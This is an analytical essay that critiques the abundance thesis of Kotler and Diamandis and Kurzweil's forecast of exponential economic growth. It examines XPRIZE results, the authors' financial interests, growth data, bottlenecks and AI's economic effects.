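It is hard to say how close the university has come to reaching a billion people. It counts more than 15,000 alumni and says on a help page that it has "inspired" over 200,000 leaders. Even the larger figure is only 0.02 per cent of a billion. A fairer measure would be the number of people whom alumni have helped through their companies and projects, but the university's figures cover only participants.

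### How an incentive prize works

An incentive prize reverses the usual order of research funding. A sponsor publishes a measurable target, teams raise their own money to reach it, and the sponsor pays only the winner. Diamandis modeled the XPRIZE on the Orteig Prize, which offered $25,000 for the first non-stop flight between New York and Paris. Brand (2008), in *Peter Diamandis, "Long-term X Prizes"*, reports that nine teams spent $400,000 on the attempt, sixteen times the reward. Brand also reports that US air passenger numbers rose thirty-fold within eighteen months of Lindbergh's flight. The prize was not the only cause of that growth, since the government had just begun giving private airlines contracts to carry mail.

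Teams that together spend sixteen times the prize money must expect some other benefit. Diamandis said in MIT Technology Review's *The Impresario Who Sells Prizes* that teams use the publicity to attract investors who would otherwise refuse to pay for a rocket. He told LEADERS in 2025 that a good prize must also "catalyze a new market".

Kotler and Diamandis value prizes because cheap technology does not reach everyone on its own. *Abundance* names three forces that work alongside exponential technology: small groups of independent inventors, rich "technophilanthropists", and the "rising billion", the world's poorest people as they come online. A prize can combine all three when a philanthropist pays inventors to solve a problem that poor people face and the market has neglected. Prizes also let a few rich people decide which problems receive attention. When Danaylov interviewed Kotler again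 in 2026, he asked whether such donors were visionaries or "new robber barons".

By Diamandis's count, teams had won all but two of XPRIZE's competitions by 2022. This record is weak evidence of the competitions' social value, because a team wins by meeting the target, regardless of what happens afterward. Diamandis partly accepts this point, saying that if teams won every prize, the targets would be too easy.

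### Three prizes and what followed

The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for a privately funded, reusable craft that could carry three people to an altitude of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. Scaled Composites won it with SpaceShipOne on 4 October 2004. The prize showed that a private team could do this, and it led directly to a business. Behar (2012) describes Richard Branson's SpaceShipTwo as the prize's offspring.

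The market developed much more slowly than the technology. Branson's company, Virgin Galactic, made its first commercial flight in 2023, nineteen years after the prize, and sold seats for hundreds of thousands of dollars. Private spaceflight became a large industry in those years, but mostly through SpaceX, which Elon Musk founded in 2002. SpaceX did not compete for the prize, and it built its rockets with help from large NASA contracts. The prize may have made investors and regulators more open to private spaceflight, but it is hard to tell how much of the industry would have grown anyway.

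The Google Lunar X Prize, announced in 2007, offered $20 million to the first privately funded team to land a robot on the Moon, drive it 500 metres and send back high-definition video. XPRIZE extended the deadline several times and closed the competition without a winner in 2018, when no finalist could launch in time. Some teams carried on, including Israel's SpaceIL, whose lander reached the Moon in 2019 but crashed on landing. In 2024 the American company Intuitive Machines, which had not been a finalist, made the first soft landing on the Moon by a private spacecraft, with NASA paying it to deliver instruments. The prize created teams and gave them experience, but having NASA as a dependable customer did more to get a lander built.

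The Global Learning XPRIZE is the best test of the argument about abundance because it addressed a basic need of people who could not pay. Musk funded the $15 million competition, which began in 2014. Teams had to write open-source tablet software that would teach children aged seven to ten to read, write and do arithmetic without a school or an adult's help. EdSurge's *The 5-Year, $15 Million Global Learning XPRIZE Competition Is Over* (2019) reports that 198 teams applied. Five finalists received $1 million each in 2017, and the remaining $10 million was set aside for the team whose software produced the largest gains in a field trial.

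The trial was unusually rigorous for a prize. It ran for fifteen months in rural Tanzania and included a comparison group of children without the software. XPRIZE's *Global Learning* mentions 2,500 tablets in 141 villages, while McReynolds, Naderzad and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Learning at Scale in Developing Countries*, count over 2,000 children in 168 villages. The larger village count probably includes the comparison villages, since six equal groups of 28 villages make 168, and five groups, one for each finalist, make 140.

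When XPRIZE announced the results in 2019, it said that more than nine in ten of the children had been unable to read a single word of Swahili at the start, and that the trial had halved this share. That is a real achievement for children with little or no schooling, but over two in five still could not read a word after fifteen months with a tablet. The children were also compared only with their own earlier performance, so the figure does not show how much of the gain came from the software.

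According to XPRIZE, the judges could not distinguish the results of the top two teams, so Kitkit School, from Berkeley and Seoul, and onebillion, from London and Nairobi, received $5 million each. All five finalists' programs are free to download in Swahili and English.

The software was the cheapest part of the project to copy. More than 700 people helped run the trial, and its partners included UNESCO, the World Food Programme and the Tanzanian government. McReynolds and colleagues, who analysed data from the finalist RoboTutor, devote much of their paper to assumptions about the project that failed in the field and how they worked around them. On its page *What is the Global Learning XPRIZE?*, Carnegie Mellon University, which developed RoboTutor, calls the competition a proof of concept, "a start, not an end".

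Onebillion has since expanded to 17 countries and wants to reach every primary school child in Malawi by 2029. That would be a larger social result than anything the Ansari prize produced. But it would come ten years after the award and through schools, whereas the prize was meant for children who had none. Someone other than the pupils' families would also have to pay for the tablets. A prize can lead to a working demonstration, but it can't make up for customers' lack of money. In all three cases the prize helped to produce a technical capability, and wider use depended on a buyer, whether rich tourists, NASA, or governments and donors.

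### Do the authors profit from the thesis?

Diamandis has a large financial interest in people believing that exponential technologies will transform every industry. One full session of Singularity's executive programme brings in up to $1.9 million at list price. He also co-founded BOLD Capital Partners, which invests in such technologies and managed $500 million, according to the Milken Institute's *Peter Diamandis*. The profile also lists roles at the health companies Fountain Life, Celularity and Vaxxinity. Kotler has less at stake. He shares in the books' earnings, but his organisation, the Flow Research Collective, studies peak performance, which people may want whether or not technology brings abundance.

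Singularity Weblog's *The Emperor Has No Clothes* argues that the university has succeeded mainly in feeding its own growth and hype, and that Wikipedia and Khan Academy, a free teaching site, educate far more people for the money. Some of the praise comes from inside the university. A reviewer of *Bold* in the NZ Herald disclosed that he taught at Singularity University, which he called "effectively an 'abundance think-tank'", and said he had been a pessimist until he joined the faculty.

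Diamandis is open about his financial interest. In SUCCESS's *Abundantly Clear*, he says that the world's biggest problems are also its biggest market opportunities, and that a person can "save the world and become a billionaire in the process". This is compatible with sincere belief, since someone who truly expected these technologies to end scarcity would probably invest in them and teach others about them.

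This reply works better for investments than for courses. An investor loses money if the companies fail, so investing in them is some evidence of sincerity. Someone selling a course gets paid as soon as the customer believes the claim, even if it later proves false. Even investments are imperfect evidence, because a health company can make its owners rich by treating wealthy patients, without making medicine affordable for anyone else.

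The authors' financial interest is a good reason to check their examples, since any mistakes are likely to favour the thesis, as most of the mistakes in their account of the PRIMA trial do. But that interest cannot make the thesis false. Epoch AI's measurements of chip prices and the reading scores in Tanzania would be the same if Diamandis had never sold a course.

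## Does faster computing bring faster social and economic progress?

The tablets in Tanzania, the retinal implant and Uber's air taxis all depended on things that cheaper chips could not supply. Critics of technological optimism generalise from such cases. Computing is one input among many, so a fall in its price matters only in proportion to its share of total costs. Once computing is cheap, a further million-fold improvement saves little unless people find ways to use it in place of other things. They still have to pay for housing, food, energy, care and other people's time, and these improve slowly. If the critics are right, Kurzweil's law could hold for computing while incomes grew no faster than before.

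### Kurzweil's forecast for the economy

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil applied the law to the American economy and predicted that its underlying growth rate would double about every decade. He wrote in the heading that the growth of the 1990s "Was Not a Bubble". He also thought that share prices should triple, because investors were still assuming linear growth.

The essay doesn't state a starting rate, but it mentions 3.5% a year, the "speed limit" that Kurzweil said the Federal Reserve considered safe and that he thought was too low. The table doubles that rate every ten years and compares it with growth calculated from the official index in FRED's *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)* (2026).

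| Year | Kurzweil's doubling, from 3.5% | Measured growth that year | Average over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 3.5% | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| 2010 | 7% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 2020 | 14% | −2.1% | 1.9% |
| 2025 | 20% | 2.1% | 2.4% |

The pandemic explains the fall in 2020, but not the averages. On Kurzweil's path, the economy would have been nine or ten times as large in 2025 as in 2000, but it was only 1.7 times as large. The decade with the fastest growth since 1950 was the 1960s, when the economy grew 4.3% a year and few businesses owned a computer.

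Kurzweil seems to have mistaken a boom for an exponential trend. US economic growth rose from 2.7% in 1995 to 4.8% in 1999, and he took this as the point where the growth rate itself began to rise visibly. He expected later recessions to be "shallow and short lived", but in 2009 output fell 2.6%, the largest annual drop since 1946. He also mocked forecasts for the state pension system because, by his account, they assumed growth of only 3.5% a year for fifty years, but growth has averaged 2.1% since 2000.

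None of this rules out a later acceleration. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) looked for early signs of one. It defined an economic singularity as the time when growth passes 20% a year. Kurzweil's doubling would have reached that rate in 2025.

Nordhaus's model depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily producers replace one input with another when relative prices change. Suppose that computers and software, which he calls information capital, improve quickly while the supply of labour barely grows. There are three possible outcomes:

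- **Elasticity below one:** cheap information is of little use without more workers. Its share of income shrinks towards zero, and the slow input sets the growth rate.
- **Elasticity of exactly one:** the shares stay constant and growth is steady.
- **Elasticity above one:** producers keep shifting towards information capital until it earns nearly all income. Since information capital also helps to produce more of itself, growth accelerates without limit.

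In Nordhaus's simulation, growth goes "off the charts" after about 70 years if the elasticity is 1.25 and information capital improves by 10% a year. He then ran six tests on American data that mostly ended between 2012 and 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | close to one | ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rising | peaked in the 1950s, about 1% a year in 2000–2014 | negative |
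| Capital's share of income rising | up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | weakly positive |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | has grown slightly slower than output since 1960 | negative |
| Information capital a growing share of all capital | yes, but slowly | weakly positive |
| Unmeasured gains showing up in other industries | no broad sign of them | negative |

Nordhaus projected the trends from the two positive tests and put the singularity about a century away or more. Those dates deserve little weight because they rest on the kind of straight-line projection that Kurzweil warns against, and Nordhaus calls the exercise "primitive". The negative results are stronger because they need no projection, although the data are too old to show any effect of recent AI.

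### What GDP leaves out

Defenders of the optimistic view reply that the growth figures leave out most of what computing provides. GDP counts what people pay, so a free map or encyclopedia adds almost nothing to it. Kotler and Diamandis, for example, estimate that an average smartphone from 2010 contained over a million dollars' worth of 1980s technology, and that a current one contains $7.1 million worth. They argue that if wealth means access to capabilities, nearly seven billion people have become multimillionaires.

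That method cannot measure welfare. At $7.1 million each, seven billion phones would be worth about $50 quadrillion, some 400 times what the world produces in a year. The 1980s price shows what a few governments and companies would once have paid for the equipment, not what it is worth to a phone owner today, who can't spend the $7.1 million on food or rent.

Economists get more useful figures by asking people how much money they would accept to give up a service. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2019) used this method in *GDP-B* and found that counting the free benefits of Facebook would have added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth. Average annual growth fell by 1.6 points between the 1990s and the following decade. Making up that difference would take at least fifteen services as valuable as Facebook, though part of the slowdown came from slower growth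 in the workforce, which has nothing to do with computing.

Kurzweil argued in 2001 that official statistics overstated inflation by at least one percentage point a year because they missed improvements in quality. Correcting for a one-point error would not remove the slowdown, because it would raise growth in both decades, to 4.4% in the 1990s and 2.9% in the 2010s. For his forecast to be right, the error would have had to grow from nothing in 2000 to about twelve points a year in 2020.

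In his sixth test, Nordhaus considers the remaining possibility, that statisticians miss improvements in the computers and software that businesses buy. If so, the firms using them would produce more from the same measured inputs, and productivity would appear to surge outside the technology industry, but he found no broad surge.

Computing has still made people better off. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, points to the productivity boom that information technology brought in the 1990s, and to studies that found large gains for consumers from online shopping and for households from good internet access. These examples refute economist Paul Krugman's 1998 prediction that the internet would matter no more than the fax machine. But Kurzweil predicted permanently faster growth, which a one-time gain, even a large one, does not produce.

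### Bottlenecks

Simple arithmetic shows why an exponential input can have such a modest effect. Suppose that a share *s* of all costs goes to tasks that computers make *k* times as productive, that nothing else changes, and that the remaining tasks are still necessary in the same proportions. Output from the same resources is then multiplied by

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If *s* is 20%, a tenfold improvement in computing raises output by 22%. A million-fold improvement raises it by just under 25%, which is the limit even if computing were free. The later doublings on Kurzweil's charts therefore add almost nothing to output.

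The assumption of fixed proportions is restrictive. People do substitute, as they did when email replaced letters, and they find new uses for things that become cheaper, so Nordhaus treats the elasticity of substitution as an empirical question. He found that consumers have spent a growing share of their money on information technology, as the optimists would hope. Across 89 categories of spending, however, the goods whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of budgets over time. This shift has slowed consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year, but for growth to accelerate, spending would have to shift toward those goods instead.

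Food and energy, which are central to abundance, have improved much more slowly than computing. In *Moore's Curse* (2015), the Canadian scientist Vaclav Smil reported that American maize yields had risen by about 2% a year since 1950, a rate that takes 35 years to double them, and that the efficiency of steam turbines rose by about 1.5% a year during the twentieth century. Solar power is the best counterexample. Electricity from new solar plants became almost 90% cheaper between 2009 and 2019, mainly because manufacturers made panels in enormous numbers and learned to make them better, not because panels became digital. A household still needs a grid or a battery to have power at night.

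Computing has bottlenecks of its own. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) finds that access to power, transmission lines and suitable sites now matters as much to the expansion of AI as better models and chips. He estimates that a 200-megawatt training campus costs about $8.2 billion, two-thirds of it for computing equipment. Even if that equipment were free, the buildings and power infrastructure would still cost about $2.7 billion.

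Research is another bottleneck. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the source for the eighteen-fold rise in chip research that Becker used against Kurzweil's model. That rise took place between 1971 and 2014, so the research needed for each doubling itself doubled about every ten years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues also found rising research effort and falling research productivity in every industry, product and set of firms they examined.

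A comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that the word "harder" is odd here. After 25 doublings, chips are over 30 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so each new doubling adds far more than the first did and unsurprisingly takes more people. This is a good objection to treating exponential growth as normal, but it does not help Kurzweil, who treats it that way. The practical problem also remains, because the number of human researchers cannot keep multiplying forever.

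A bottleneck can cancel most of the gain from a new tool. In a 2026 study of software development, described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. The formula above would give this result if writing code made up a little over a third of the work. Someone still has to decide what to build, then review and test it. Downloads did not rise to match the extra code, so some of it may also be of little use.

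### Poverty, electricity, water and phones

Kotler and Diamandis rely less on GDP than on direct measures of welfare. They report that over the past twenty years more than 200 million people escaped extreme poverty, over a billion gained electricity and more than two billion gained safe drinking water. They also report that from 2012 to 2025 the number of people online rose from 2.4 billion to over 5.5 billion, and smartphone owners from about one billion to over seven billion.

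Most of these claims are reasonable, and one is too modest. World Bank estimates show that the number of people in extreme poverty has fallen by more than 500 million since 2005. The World Health Organization and UNICEF report gains in access to drinking water on the scale that Kotler and Diamandis describe, though they counted 2.1 billion people without safely managed drinking water in 2024. The smartphone figure must be wrong, because it would mean that 1.5 billion more people own smartphones than are online. GSMA, the mobile operators' association, counted about 4.3 billion owners in 2023. Kotler and Diamandis probably used a count of subscriptions, and many people have more than one.

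The gains are large, but they don't follow Moore's law. The number of people online grew by 6.6% a year, a rate that doubles it every eleven years. This growth must level off soon because the world will run out of people to connect.

Most of this progress also had causes other than faster computing. China and India account for much of the fall in poverty, through farm reforms, factories, trade and roads. People need electricity before they can use a computer, and most of those who gained it did so because governments and utilities extended the grid. Safe water requires wells, pipes and treatment plants. Computers helped to plan and run these systems, but no one has shown that faster chips made them spread faster.

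Communication is the clear exception, since cheap chips made the smartphone possible, and better communication has also helped reduce poverty. In *The Long-Run Poverty and Gender Impacts of Mobile Money*, Suri and Jack (2016) estimated that M-Pesa, a payment service that works on basic phones, had lifted 194,000 Kenyan households, or 2% of the country's total, out of poverty. That is a large effect for a single service. Kotler and Diamandis are right that some gains lead to others, but they claim that gains "multiply" without estimating by how much.

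Averages also don't show who benefits. Katsomitros reports in *The future is upon us* that Kotler, interviewed during the Covid-19 lockdowns, "grudgingly" conceded that technology had worsened some inequalities and created new ones. Kotler then argued that income gaps matter less than they used to, because technology now gives people so much for free. His argument holds for maps, music and encyclopedias, but much less for housing or nursing care, which have not become free and for which richer people can outbid others.

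In the same interview, Kotler called fears of AI and mass unemployment "kind of silly" and described automation as a retraining problem. Diamandis now sounds more worried. In *AI Is Creating Two Different Futures for Young People* (2026), he writes that companies are automating "the bottom rungs of the career ladder" before anyone has worked out how young people will climb it, though he adds that AI is not to blame for every weakness in the job market.

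Kotler's account of the Covid-19 vaccines has changed as well. In the lockdown interview, he called the 71 vaccines already in development the greatest proof of the power of exponential technology. In the 2026 summary, which he reads aloud, the vaccines are an example of cooperation in which scientists shared data across borders, regulators sped up approvals and companies rearranged supply chains. Both accounts are partly right, but the later one attributes the vaccines to cooperation, which does not grow exponentially as computing power does.

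Kotler and Diamandis call cooperation the "last mile" of abundance and the real bottleneck of the age. The phrase comes from the telephone network, where the main lines were in place by the mid-twentieth century but wiring individual homes remained slow and expensive, especially in the countryside. They thereby accept much of the critics' case, because the benefits of fast technology then depend on something slow. They say neuroscience has made cooperation "trainable" through techniques that increase empathy and synchronise groups, but this remedy is less convincing. Rural Americans got telephones in large part because the federal government began lending money for the lines in 1949. Sharing costs between countries is a similar problem, and training people to cooperate would not settle who pays.

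### AI as a possible exception

AI could escape these limits if it can also do the slow tasks, including research. Nordhaus uses aircraft to illustrate the difference between partial and full automation. Going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none removes the limit.

Growth economists often describe research with an equation like this one:

dA/dt = δ · R · A^φ

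Technology's growth rate is δ · R · A^(φ−1), where *A* is the level of technology, *R* is research effort, δ is a constant, and φ captures how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. If φ is below one, as Bloom and colleagues' results imply, technology keeps growing at a steady rate only if research effort grows (1 − φ) times as fast as technology does. For chips, density grew by about 35% a year and research effort by about 7%, so 1 − φ is about 0.2. Bloom and colleagues estimate that 1 − φ is about 3 for the whole American economy.

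Human research effort grows slowly because it takes decades to raise and train a scientist. If AI could do all the research, effort could grow as fast as the supply of computing power, more than enough to speed up growth even with a ratio of 3. Better technology would also produce more AI researchers, which would improve the technology further. This is Kurzweil's first feedback loop, no longer limited by the number of human scientists. For chips, where φ is about 0.8, the equation then gives faster-than-exponential growth.

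The effect of faster computing on economic growth depends on whether machines can do all the essential work or only most of it. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, show that full automation can make growth explode, but that a few essential tasks that resist automation can hold it down, however good machines become at everything else. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Restrepo assumes that computers can eventually do all the work essential to growth. Output then grows in line with computing power, while labour's share of income falls towards zero. Under that assumption, Kurzweil's link between computing and the economy would hold, though most people would benefit only if they owned capital or received a share of its income. Physical experiments, clinical trials and construction are the most obvious tasks that might stay slow and limit growth.

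AI's abilities have grown faster than people expected. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had underestimated AI's progress. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. This supports Kotler and Diamandis's claim that people underestimate fast change.

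Automated research is also advancing, but unevenly. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed an estimated 46% of the two- to four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Even if AI did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their current pace, research would go less than twice as fast. It would speed up dramatically only if people had almost none of the work left to do.

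The economic effects of AI so far are small. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. The effect is modest because the country imports most of the equipment. The estimate also covers only spending on AI, not what AI helps people to produce. Furman thinks there are signs of higher productivity, but calls them "debatable and not large". Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, reach a similar view, and think the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes older than generative AI. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies said AI had any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

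BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts GDP growth at an annual rate of 4.3%, up from 2.2% in the second quarter. The agency attributes the increase mainly to faster investment and a recovery in government spending, so this one strong quarter is not yet evidence that AI has made the economy more productive.

These findings fit two explanations. Bottlenecks may be absorbing the gains, as they seem to in software, or businesses may need more time to adapt. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. If delay is the reason, productivity growth should speed up as more firms adopt AI, including in industries that sell no technology. Nordhaus did not find that pattern in data up to 2014, but repeating the test on the next few years of data could distinguish between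 the two explanations.
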